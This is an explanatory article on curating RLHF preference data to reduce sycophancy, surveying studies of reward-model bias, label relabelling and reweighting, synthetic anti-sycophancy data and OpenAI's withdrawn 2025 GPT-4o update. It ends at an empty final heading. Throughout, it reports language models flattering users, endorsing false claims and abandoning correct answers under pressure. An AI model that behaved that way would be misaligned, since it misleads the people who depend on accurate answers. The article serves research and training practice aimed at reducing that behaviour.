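# Curating RLHF preference data to reduce sycophancy

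## How preference comparisons come to reward agreement

Sycophancy in a language model means agreeing with or validating a user when the facts or the situation call for correction. For example, a user writes that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and the model replies that this is basically right. Agreeing with a user who is right is warranted agreement, which training should not remove. Sycophancy is a difficult subject largely because the two can look identical in a transcript until somebody checks the claim.

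Developers first train a chat assistant's model on a very large body of text, then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach it to imitate example responses. Preference training usually follows. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected by a person or another model. Curating this data means deciding which pairs to train on, how to label them and how much weight to give them. To reduce sycophancy, curators need to make sure that the pairs do not reward agreement for its own sake.

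### From comparisons to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use preference pairs to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning the results of paired contests into ratings. It sets the probability that response A beats response B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 for A raises it to about 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Adding the same constant to every response's reward doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between rewards.

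The developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for differing from the model they started with. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Best-of-N selection draws N responses to a prompt from an unchanged language model, scores them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. A larger N selects more strongly for high reward, which makes best-of-N an easy way to see which kinds of responses a reward model scores highly.

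The labels are these procedures' only source of information about what is true. If labellers pick the agreeable response over the correct one often enough, training rewards agreement.

### The first evidence, from Anthropic's data

Ajeya Cotra suggested in 2021 that training on human judgments might produce models that seek approval. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause of sycophancy in preference data. They first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all sycophantic in some way. When asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

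They then had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset of human choices. It compared each pair on 23 features, including which response was more truthful, more polite, more concise, and closer to the beliefs the user had stated or implied. Each feature took the value +1, 0 or −1. A Bayesian logistic regression estimated how much each feature, with the others held equal, changed the probability that the human had chosen a response. The prior for every effect was centred on zero, so it favoured neither a positive nor a negative effect for any feature. The fitted model predicted unseen choices with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) trained on the same data.

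No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences raised it, as did being truthful. Belief-matching remained among the strongest predictors when the team left out parts of the data or hid individual features, although authoritativeness was sometimes a stronger predictor. So hh-rlhf modestly rewards both truth and agreement, which becomes a problem when the two conflict.

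The regression cannot isolate those conflicts. GPT-4 judged which response agreed more with the user but not whether the user was right, so the estimated effect of agreement averages over cases where agreeing was warranted and cases where it wasn't.

For direct conflicts, Sharma and colleagues wrote a second test using 266 misconceptions, sorted into eight levels of difficulty. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. The sycophantic reply usually scored below a correction that also explained the error, but at the hardest level it still scored higher 45% of the time. Both figures are for unusually persuasive falsehoods, because the team had selected each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts according to another preference model. The 95% figure is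 also probably due as much to the terseness of the bare corrections as to a preference for agreement.

People did better, though not reliably. Five crowd workers without internet access compared each sycophantic reply with a correction that included an explanation. They tended to choose the correction, but less consistently as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not hold the belief in the prompt, which should have made them better judges than the user. Collecting more labels of the same kind would therefore not fully solve the problem.

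Later reward models vary widely on a related measure, how often they abandon a correct choice once the user suggests a different answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rates for five models, ranging from 25% to 87% on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 12% to 58% on PlausibleQA, another question set.

Optimizing responses with Claude 2's preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, feedback became more slanted toward users' stated tastes, and the model repeated users' mistakes more often. Best-of-N selection with N up to 32 reduced both repeated mistakes and wrong answers given to match the user. But it left more sycophancy than the same preference model did when the researchers put an explicit request for truthful responses before the conversation. Sharma and colleagues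 also found sycophancy already present when reinforcement learning began, so preference data cannot be its only source.

### Checking whether the user was right

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) adds a judgment that the regression lacked, which is whether agreement was appropriate. A prompted language model gives each claim a user makes one of seven validity labels. These run from valid through contested to invalid, with separate labels for matters of faith or value and for private experiences that no outsider can check. The model then rates the response on a seven-step scale of agreeableness, from strong challenge to explicit validation. Agreement counts as inappropriate only when the claim called for correction and the response failed to challenge it.

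The team ran this grader over three datasets of human choices: HH-RLHF (the same Anthropic data), Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Their main measure, the margin, is how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The last column of the table gives the margin for inappropriate agreement alone.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin (points) | Margin, inappropriate agreement only |
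|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

The direction matches the 2023 result and fits Myra Cheng and colleagues' finding that social sycophancy is slightly more common in preferred than in rejected responses. But most of the preference for agreeable responses disappears once the count excludes warranted agreement. On valid factual claims, where a labeller who picks the agreeing response is doing the job well, the margin was +14.5 in HH-RLHF and +14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that preferred responses were less likely to push back against users who were right.

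The averages combine kinds of claim with very different margins. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference for validation was also stronger when users signalled that they did not want to hear disagreement. Even in Community Alignment, the margin on invalid factual claims was +10.1 among US annotators, based on 375 comparisons.

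The reliability of these figures depends on the grader. It matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items, but three different grading models agreed only moderately about which responses in the preference pairs were inappropriately agreeable (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was between 0.39 and 0.52). The overall agreeableness margins had the same sign under all three models. Random grading errors tend to shrink a measured gap, so the true margins for inappropriate agreement could well be somewhat larger than 2 points.

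The annotation protocol may explain part of the contrast between datasets. HH-RLHF had crowd workers pick the more helpful response as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors to a public website, who compare responses that usually come from two different models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, describes annotators in five countries who earned $28 to $90 an hour, completed a training phase and attention tests, and chose among four responses. For the opening turn, the researchers had prompted a model to make three of the four different from one another. Trained annotators comparing contrasting answers may well judge a flattering response by different standards than website visitors voting for a favourite.

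Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and about 52% in Community Alignment, so ties do not explain the contrast.

Another possible explanation is who wrote the prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses, since someone who holds a misconception will tend to favour the reply that shares it. Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but Community Alignment fits it less well because its annotators also wrote many of their own prompts, including every prompt after the first turn. The datasets also differ in their topics and candidate responses. Separating these explanations would require labelling the same responses under two protocols, which neither paper does.

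### How optimization enlarges a small bias

Shapira and colleagues give a reason to worry about a margin as small as 2 points. They trace mathematically how the labels affect the trained model's behaviour.

Responses to a prompt that states a false belief can either endorse the belief or correct it. Comparing two endorsements shows which one people prefer, but not how endorsement ranks against correction, and the same is true of comparing two corrections. Only a comparison between an endorsement and a correction can create a reward gap, which is the average reward of endorsements minus that of corrections. This holds for an idealized reward model that has unlimited data and can give any response any score.

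The size of the reward gap follows from what Shapira and colleagues call the mixed-pair bias statistic. This is the average, over all mixed pairs, of the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that labellers choose the agreeing response. If the Bradley-Terry formula can reproduce the labellers' choices exactly, the statistic equals the reward gap, so a positive statistic means agreeing responses get more reward on average. If the formula fits only approximately, the gap is still positive as long as the bias is large compared with the fitting error.

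Agreement can win most comparisons with corrections and still get a lower average reward, because lopsided losses lower the average log-odds a lot. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of these comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, so the reward model scores it lower.

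In the idealized form of KL-penalized RLHF, the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to its probability under the base model multiplied by exp(β × reward), where β sets the strength of optimization. Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when agreement is positively correlated with exp(β × reward) among responses sampled from the base model.

A small example shows the scale. Suppose every agreeing response to a prompt has the same reward, and so does every correcting response. Labellers choose the agreeing response in 60 of 100 mixed pairs. The reward gap is then ln(60/40) = ln(1.5), or about 0.405. If the base model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, the trained model agrees with probability

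0.3 × 1.5^β / (0.3 × 1.5^β + 0.7).

This rate is 39% at β = 1 and 68% at β = 4, with the same labels but stronger training on them. If labellers had instead chosen agreement in 45 of 100 mixed pairs, training at β = 4 would have cut the rate from 30% to 16%. A moderate change in the labels can therefore change whether training raises or lowers the rate.

The example's 60 in 100 is roughly in line with real data. In the Meta figures for HH-RLHF, people chose an inappropriately agreeing response over an acceptable one in 8.8% of comparisons, and chose the acceptable one in 6.4%. So when only one response agreed inappropriately, people preferred it about 58% of the time. The corresponding shares are about 55% for Chatbot Arena and 50% for Community Alignment. These are averages over many prompts, and the comparisons only roughly match the definition of a mixed pair.

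In DPO, β has the opposite effect because it multiplies the KL penalty, so a larger value means a weaker update. The example's β = 4 corresponds to β = 0.25 in DPO's notation.

The result also depends on how often the base model agrees with the false belief before training. A model that agrees only 1% of the time reaches just 5% at β = 4, because training has few agreeing responses to promote. Such responses are rare in a model that is confident of the facts whatever the user says.

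Real rewards also vary within each group, so the average gap determines the direction of the change in sycophancy only when optimization is weak. As β grows, the exponential gives increasing weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreement earns more on average, but a few corrections score far above everything else. Weak optimization makes the model more sycophantic in this case, and strong optimization makes it less so. The reverse can happen when corrections earn more on average but a few sycophantic responses score far higher.

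Best-of-N behaves similarly but depends only on how the responses rank by reward. In the 60-in-100 example, every agreeing response scores higher than every correction, if only slightly, so best-of-N picks an agreeing response whenever at least one of the N samples agrees. With N = 4 that happens 76% of the time, and it would happen just as often if the reward gap were a tenth of the size. In practice the scores of the two groups overlap, which slows the effect.

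### Testing the mechanism on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how common positive gaps are using factual questions to which a user adds a tentative guess or, after the model has answered, "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to correct it. They scored the responses with three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar across the reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts.

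So on most of these prompts the reward favoured correction, and optimization should reduce sycophancy there. The best-of-N test supports this. The researchers split the prompts by the sign of the gap and used a reward model to pick the best of N responses from a different language model, trained only with SFT. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. The same language model was also more sycophantic after further training with reinforcement learning.

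The sign test is a weaker check than it sounds, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winners. It does show that a gap measured on one model's instructed responses carries over to another model's ordinary ones. The 30 to 40% figure is less certain because the two sets of responses came from different instructions and the team did not control for length or warmth of tone. Part of the gap may therefore reflect higher rewards for encouraging prose. The experiment also starts from finished reward models, so it does not measure the mixed-pair bias in the human labels behind them. The link from labels to reward rests on the theorem.

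## Finding biased comparisons and deleting, relabelling or reweighting them

When labellers choose the agreeing response over the correcting one in 60 of 100 mixed pairs, a curator can close the resulting reward gap by flipping 10 labels, which leaves 50 wins each. A curator who deletes pairs instead has to remove 20 of the 60 that the agreeing response won, leaving 40 wins each, because deleting a pair doesn't add a win for correction. Reweighting can reach the same balance while keeping every pair, by counting each of those 60 as two-thirds of a pair.

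In the idealized model, balancing the comparisons only stops training from raising the rate of agreement. Lowering that rate requires corrections to win more often than they lose. Reducing agreement's share of wins to 40% takes flipping 20 labels or deleting about 33 comparisons.

Flipping labels is more efficient than deleting pairs, but its mistakes do more harm, because flipping a correct label creates a wrong one, while deleting the pair only loses a correct one. Flipping therefore increases the number of correct labels only if more than half of the flipped labels were wrong. Deletion raises the share of correct labels as long as errors are more common among the deleted pairs than in the rest of the data.

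### Telling sycophancy from warranted agreement

The simplest filter would delete every pair in which the more agreeable response won. Going by Meta's figures for HH-RLHF, at most about a quarter of the deleted pairs would have a sycophantic winner. Many of the others would be examples of warranted agreement, and in the remaining data the more agreeable response would never win. A reward model trained on that data could learn to favour contradicting users, even when they are right.

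The curator therefore has to judge the user's claim as well as the response. This is feasible for facts anyone can look up but much harder for contested or personal claims. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) avoids this judgment with a test that removes the user's stated opinion from the prompt, generates fresh responses and has a grader check whether the substance has changed. If the model gives the same answer either way, its agreement was not a reaction to the user's opinion. The test is hard to apply to old datasets whose models are no longer available, and it misses cases where the model would have made the user's mistake anyway.

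### Detecting biased labels with influence functions

Curators can also look for suspicious pairs through their effect on the reward model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how a slight increase in one training pair's weight would change the reward model's errors on a small, trusted validation set. The influence of a training pair d is

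I(d) = −∇L_val^T H^(−1) ∇ℓ(d).

Here ℓ(d) is the reward model's loss on the pair, which is high when the model gives the recorded choice a low probability. L_val is the total loss on the validation pairs, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇ℓ(d) shows how the pair's loss changes with the parameters. Multiplying it by −H^(−1) gives the shift in the trained parameters that extra weight on the pair would cause. Multiplying that shift by the validation gradient gives its effect on the validation loss. A positive score means more weight on the pair would make the reward model worse at predicting the validation choices. The curator flags every pair whose score exceeds a chosen threshold.

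The validation set determines which bias the method finds. To look for sycophancy, Min and colleagues used 171 pairs in which the chosen response was the less sycophantic one. A training pair that rewards agreement for its own sake should raise the loss on this set. Inverting the full Hessian is infeasible for a large model, so they used an approximation and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Processing 100,000 pairs then took about 11 hours.

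To measure how well biased comparisons could be detected, the researchers needed data with known errors. They drew 15,000 pairs from hh-rlhf and had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate the sycophancy of each response from 1 to 5. They then reversed 4.17% of the labels, using pairs in which the chosen response scored lower for sycophancy than the rejected one, by less than 1.5 points. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on the altered data. In a parallel experiment, they introduced a bias towards longer responses.

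The main measure was the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of biased pairs caught against the share of sound pairs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen biased pair scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Influence functions reached 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with 0.585 for the best of four other scoring methods.

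| | Sycophancy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Labels reversed | 4.17% | 6.56% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.711 | 0.800 |
| Sound pairs wrongly flagged when catching 80% of reversed labels | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| Share of flagged pairs with a reversed label | 6.4% | 14.3% |
| Mislabelled pairs among 100 flagged in the original data | 55 | 47 |
| Mislabelled pairs among 100 random pairs in the original data | 33 | 13 |

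The fourth row follows from the first and third. About 626 of the 15,000 pairs in the sycophancy experiment had deliberately reversed labels. A threshold that catches 80% of them, about 500, also flags about 7,350 of the other 14,374 pairs. Only 6.4% of the flagged pairs contain a planted error, compared with 4.17% of the whole dataset. Flipping every flagged label would correct those 500 errors but reverse about 15 other labels for each one corrected. Some of those other labels were probably already wrong, so 6.4% understates the method's accuracy, but a curator clearly could not flip everything flagged at this threshold.

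Influence functions caught 14.8 percentage points more of the sycophantic labels than GPT-4o and 11.9 more than Gemini 1.5 Pro, at the same rate of false alarms. The prompt gave each model three worked examples and asked it to pick the more helpful and honest response. Both models date from 2024, and a current one might well match influence functions.

### What relabelling achieved

Min and colleagues had reversed 4.17% of the labels in the training data. A reward model trained on this altered data correctly predicted 55.6% of the choices in the 171 validation pairs, compared with 62.6% for one trained on the original labels. They then flipped the labels of only the highest-scoring pairs and retrained the model. Flipping the same number of labels as they had reversed raised accuracy to 62.0%. Flipping 6.26% of the labels raised it to 71.9%, higher than with the original labels.

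They suggest that the extra flips corrected biased labels already present in hh-rlhf. But the same 171 pairs were used to choose which labels to flip and to measure the improvement, so part of the gain may be specific to those pairs. However, accuracy fell from 74% to 68% on 150 pairs in which people had preferred the more sycophantic response. Some of those preferences were presumably for warranted agreement. Across both sets, the reward model trained after the largest round of flips predicted 225 of 321 choices correctly, compared with 206 before any flips and 218 with the original labels.

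The researchers also applied the detector to hh-rlhf with its original labels. Four annotators, two of them authors, chose the more helpful and honest response without seeing the original label. They disagreed with the label on 55 of the 100 pairs that the sycophancy detector ranked as most harmful, and on 33 of 100 random pairs. The often-quoted figure of 47 in 100 comes from the length experiment, where the difference from random pairs was much larger.

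A disagreement about which response is more helpful does not show that sycophancy caused the original choice. In one flagged example, the user said that online research had confirmed the model's answer that Wells Fargo is older than Bank of America. The user was right, and the chosen response's main fault was effusive thanks. In another, the user correctly reported that Myanmar's leader had seized power in a coup. The chosen response apologized at length and claimed to come from a human rights organization, but the rejected one falsely claimed to have already updated its databases. Flipping that label would reward the false claim about the databases instead, so rewriting or deleting the pair would be safer.

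Min and colleagues retrained only reward models on the repaired data, not a language model, so their results do not show how much relabelling would reduce sycophancy in an assistant's replies.

The method also needs validation pairs that resemble the training data. In the length experiment, the area under the curve fell from 0.800 to 0.620 when the validation pairs came from a different dataset. About 100 validation pairs were enough for sycophancy. Scores based on a model's internal activations may work better than influence functions. In *Concept Influence* (2026), they were better at finding the fine-tuning examples that made two models more sycophantic. However, those were single examples rather than preference pairs, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that removing 60,000 preference pairs with an activation-based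 filter did not reduce sycophancy.

### Reweighting

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose auditing preference data by the validity of the user's claim, its subject and the user's openness to disagreement, then reweighting the data before training. They worry that when a dataset is full of valid claims, its labels can favour agreement for good reasons and still teach a reward model to favour agreement in general. They audited labels but did not train a model on them, so the proposal is untested.

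Any reweighting scheme has to depend on which response won each comparison as well as on the kind of claim. If agreement wins 60 of 100 comparisons on invalid claims, doubling the weight of all 100 gives 120 against 80, which leaves the odds unchanged. An ideal reward model would therefore learn the same gap between agreement and correction as before. A real one generalises from one kind of claim to another, so extra weight on a whole category can help if labellers in that category favour correction.

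The categories of conversation that most favour agreeable responses differ between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, the margin in favour of agreeable responses was 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations and 16.3 in high-stakes ones, but in HH-RLHF it was 12.5 and 2.9. Giving more weight to high-stakes conversations might therefore reduce the pressure to agree in HH-RLHF but increase it in Chatbot Arena.

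Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, calculate a separate weight for each pair from a reward model's sensitivity to its training data. They start with a trained reward model and sample many slightly different settings of its parameters that still fit the data well. For each setting, they record the loss on every training pair and on a benchmark. If the settings that fit a particular pair well also tend to do well on the benchmark, giving that pair more weight should improve the benchmark result. The pair's susceptibility expresses this as

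χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where φ is the benchmark loss, ℓ the loss on the pair and L the average training loss. A negative susceptibility means that more weight on the pair should lower the benchmark loss.

The researchers then specify how they want several benchmark losses to change. They use a matrix calculation, the pseudo-inverse, to find the smallest set of weight adjustments predicted to produce those changes. Each pair's new weight is 1 plus the product of its adjustment and a strength setting. If the new weight is negative, they relabel the pair by swapping the chosen and rejected responses, and use the weight's absolute value.

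They tested this on length and formatting bias, using 74,508 preference pairs and a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. They aimed to lower the loss on comparisons where the correct response had the plainer style and raise it where the correct response had the more elaborate style. They swapped the labels on about 5% of the pairs. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the correct response was plainer and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when it was more elaborate, while overall accuracy changed little.

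As a side effect of this run, accuracy on prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse fell by 44 points when the correct response also had the more elaborate style. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer had beaten a short refusal. The calculation had sharply reduced the weight of these pairs, although a full answer is sometimes better than a refusal. Restoring their weights to 1 recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy without weakening the correction for style. A correction for sycophancy could similarly down-weight pairs that reward warranted agreement, because they resemble sycophancy even though they teach something correct.

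Wang and colleagues mention sycophancy as a possible extension but did not test it. The target would be defined by contrasting more and less sycophantic datasets. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips. The same weights also worked on smaller and larger Gemma 2 models but had much less effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Changing who labels

Curators could instead try to collect less biased labels by using labellers who did not write the prompts. If the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues is right, these labellers should reward agreement less, though nobody has tested this. The gain would come mainly from labellers who don't share the user's misconception. Labellers may also prefer a response because it feels supportive, and using people who didn't write the prompts would reduce that bias less.

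How much independent labelling helps should depend on how common the misconception is. Suppose people who hold a misconception choose the agreeing response 80% of the time and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. If a prompt's author holds the misconception and labels the responses, they would choose the agreeing one 80% of the time. Independent labellers would choose it 40% of the time if a fifth of them share the misconception, which reverses the bias, and 60% of the time if three-fifths do, which leaves a substantial bias towards agreement.

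Using AI judges is another way to avoid users' misconceptions, but the judges' instructions can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each value, using a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

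For each value, the team trained Llama 3.2 3B once with a rubric that emphasized the value and once with a rubric that emphasized its opposite. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposites. This 2.95-point difference had been 0.34 points at step 10 and grew at every later checkpoint the team reported.

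All 20 comparisons went in the same direction, but the team had picked the values to produce this effect. Of another 20 values chosen at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it. A neutral rubric gave 37.9%, so emphasizing the selected values added about 2 points. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can increase sycophancy, but not how often this happens in practice.

Instructing a judge model to follow principles that discourage sycophancy may not keep its rankings from rewarding it. Gaebler and colleagues had three language models rank responses using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. To find out what the rankings favoured, they fitted a reward made up of weighted scores for 89 behaviours. The fitted reward still encouraged sycophancy. When they changed the reward to penalize sycophancy, the trained models became substantially less sensitive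 to users' stated opinions, including on topics absent from training.

That correction changes the reward and leaves the comparisons as they are. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. In the 60-in-100 example, this penalty equals the reward gap. They did not test the penalty in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect when the model agrees with false claims.

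### User feedback and developers' practice

The best-known failure in a deployed product involved feedback from users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

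OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. The company trains its models on several reward signals, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The people giving the ratings had also written the prompts, so the episode fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture. But it is weak evidence, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not publish a test that separated the effects of these changes.

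The relative weight of the signals can matter as much as the labels within each one. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections 0.4 higher than agreement, while user ratings score agreement 0.8 higher than corrections. The combined reward favours agreement once the ratings have more than half the weight of the primary signal, even if no labels have changed.

OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy and released the model anyway. Afterwards it promised to add one and to let behavioural problems block a release. It also planned to revise how it collected feedback and to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Weighting long-term satisfaction might penalize flattery that people later regret, but it would still rely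 on users to notice when the model had misled them. Neither account gives the weights of the reward signals or describes how OpenAI filters individual comparisons.

Documents from 2026 give only a general picture of current practice. Anthropic's constitution describes how Claude should behave, but Gaebler and colleagues point out that such principles leave considerable latitude in what training rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta recommend more representative annotators and more varied candidate responses, but do not say whether the company has adopted either. Wang and colleagues report that the industry still relies mainly on collecting more pairs and using people and models to discard those that show unwanted biases. Their example is a set of 26 million pairs, selected from 40 million, that produced reward models with unusually little length and formatting bias.

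## Adding examples that separate agreement from correctness

Filtering, relabelling and reweighting can only use the comparisons a dataset already contains. If the users in those comparisons are usually right, or the responses rarely contradict them, a model will learn little about handling a user who is wrong, however the comparisons are weighted. Developers can instead write new examples in which the correct response disagrees with the user.

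### Random opinions about known facts

In an early attempt at Google DeepMind, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned labelled examples from 17 public language datasets into true and false claims. If a dataset labelled "this movie is great" as positive, the true claim was that the sentence expresses positive sentiment, and the false claim was that it does not. They put each claim in a message from an invented professor, who agreed or disagreed with it at random, and asked the model for its own view. The target answer depended only on whether the claim was true.

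The professor's opinion therefore gave no clue to the answer, and a model could do well only by ignoring it. But this works only for claims the model can classify as true or false. For other claims, the target answers look random, and the model may learn to guess whenever a user states an opinion. So Wei and colleagues took 100,000 examples, tested each model on the claims without the opinions, and removed from its training set the examples whose claims it got wrong.

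They fine-tuned four Flan-PaLM models, with 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, for 1,000 steps on a mix of five parts new data to one part ordinary instruction data. On questions without a correct answer, such as political ones, the models then repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often. For the smallest model the reduction was 8.8%, about a third of the 26% increase that its original instruction tuning had caused.

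Another test used 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the new training, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of these sums when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user agreed with them. Afterwards, the three larger models rejected nearly all of them in both cases, while the smallest accepted every one. Without the filter, a 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically. But the right answer in this test was always to reject the sum, so a model that contradicted every user would have scored perfectly.

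This method is supervised fine-tuning and does not change any preference labels, so later preference training on biased pairs could still reward agreement and undo some of the improvement.

### Two-sided preference pairs

The same idea applies to preference data. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, built 1,000 preference pairs from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with known answers. The user proposes a wrong answer in half of the pairs and the right answer in the other half. The table shows one pair of each kind, using an invented question.

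| User's opinion | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | I believe the answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is Sydney. Am I correct? | No, it's Canberra. | Yes, that's correct. |
| Right | I believe the answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is Canberra. Am I correct? | Yes, that's correct. | No, it's Sydney. |

If the users in the data were always wrong, the rule "contradict the user" would predict the chosen response as well as the rule "give the correct answer". Adding examples where the user is right separates the two rules, because the response that contradicts the user is then the rejected one. The examples where the user is wrong are still needed because they are mixed pairs, and in the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, only mixed pairs can create or remove a reward gap.

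Pandey trained two small models on these pairs with DPO. Mistral-7B-Instruct's rate of agreement with a user's wrong answer fell from 28% to 2%, and Gemma-2-2B-IT's fell from 52% to 28%. In pilot runs, 1,000 pairs was the smallest dataset that measurably changed Gemma's behaviour. Each training run took an hour or less on one graphics card.

The held-out set had only 50 questions, so Mistral's improvement is probably a drop from 14 sycophantic answers to one. The questions also came from the same source as the training data, which makes this an easy test of generalisation. A lower rate of agreement with wrong answers doesn't show that a model still agrees with users who are right, which has to be measured separately on the right-opinion prompts.

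As a control, Pandey trained both models on the same prompts but swapped the chosen and rejected responses at random. This involves as much training but gives no consistent reason to prefer either response. Pandey used this control to check whether a classifier trained on a model's activations to detect users' false claims could also detect false statements in general. The classifier's area under the ROC curve changed by at most 0.002 after training on the shuffled pairs and 0.026 after training on the real ones. The real pairs apparently changed how the models responded to a false claim much more than how they represented it.

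### Rewriting rejected responses to be sycophantic

Two-sided pairs need an answer key. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) avoid this need by editing an existing preference dataset, using a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They find pairs in which neither response is sycophantic and have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to be sycophantic, keeping the original preference labels.

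The researchers used it to fine-tune reward models against five biases: sycophancy, length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness. For each bias, they tested the models on 100 pairs of responses that differed mainly in that feature, and had three people judge every pair. Their main measure, miscalibration, is how often the reward model and the majority of judges chose different responses. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. But miscalibration for sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

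Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to overcorrection. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and the reward models already chose it less often. Training the models to reject it more often widened the difference.

Whether this is a failure depends on the goal. Miscalibration is measured against people's choices, but a curator trying to reduce sycophancy may want a reward model that favors flattery less than people do. The added pairs have a different weakness. The sycophantic response always loses, so the pairs include no examples where agreement should win, much like Pandey's dataset without the right-opinion half. The rewritten response was also already the worse of the two before it was rewritten, so a reward model could often predict the winner without detecting sycophancy.

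In the researchers' example, the rewrite flatters someone who asked about the benefits of exercise by telling them they are "absolutely right to ask", but it makes no false claim. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the method would stop a reward model from favouring factual errors.

As judges in the same test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, far more often than people did. A curator who used one of these three models to label new pairs would probably add the bias they were trying to remove, though newer models may do better.

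### How DPO learns to favour agreement from correct labels

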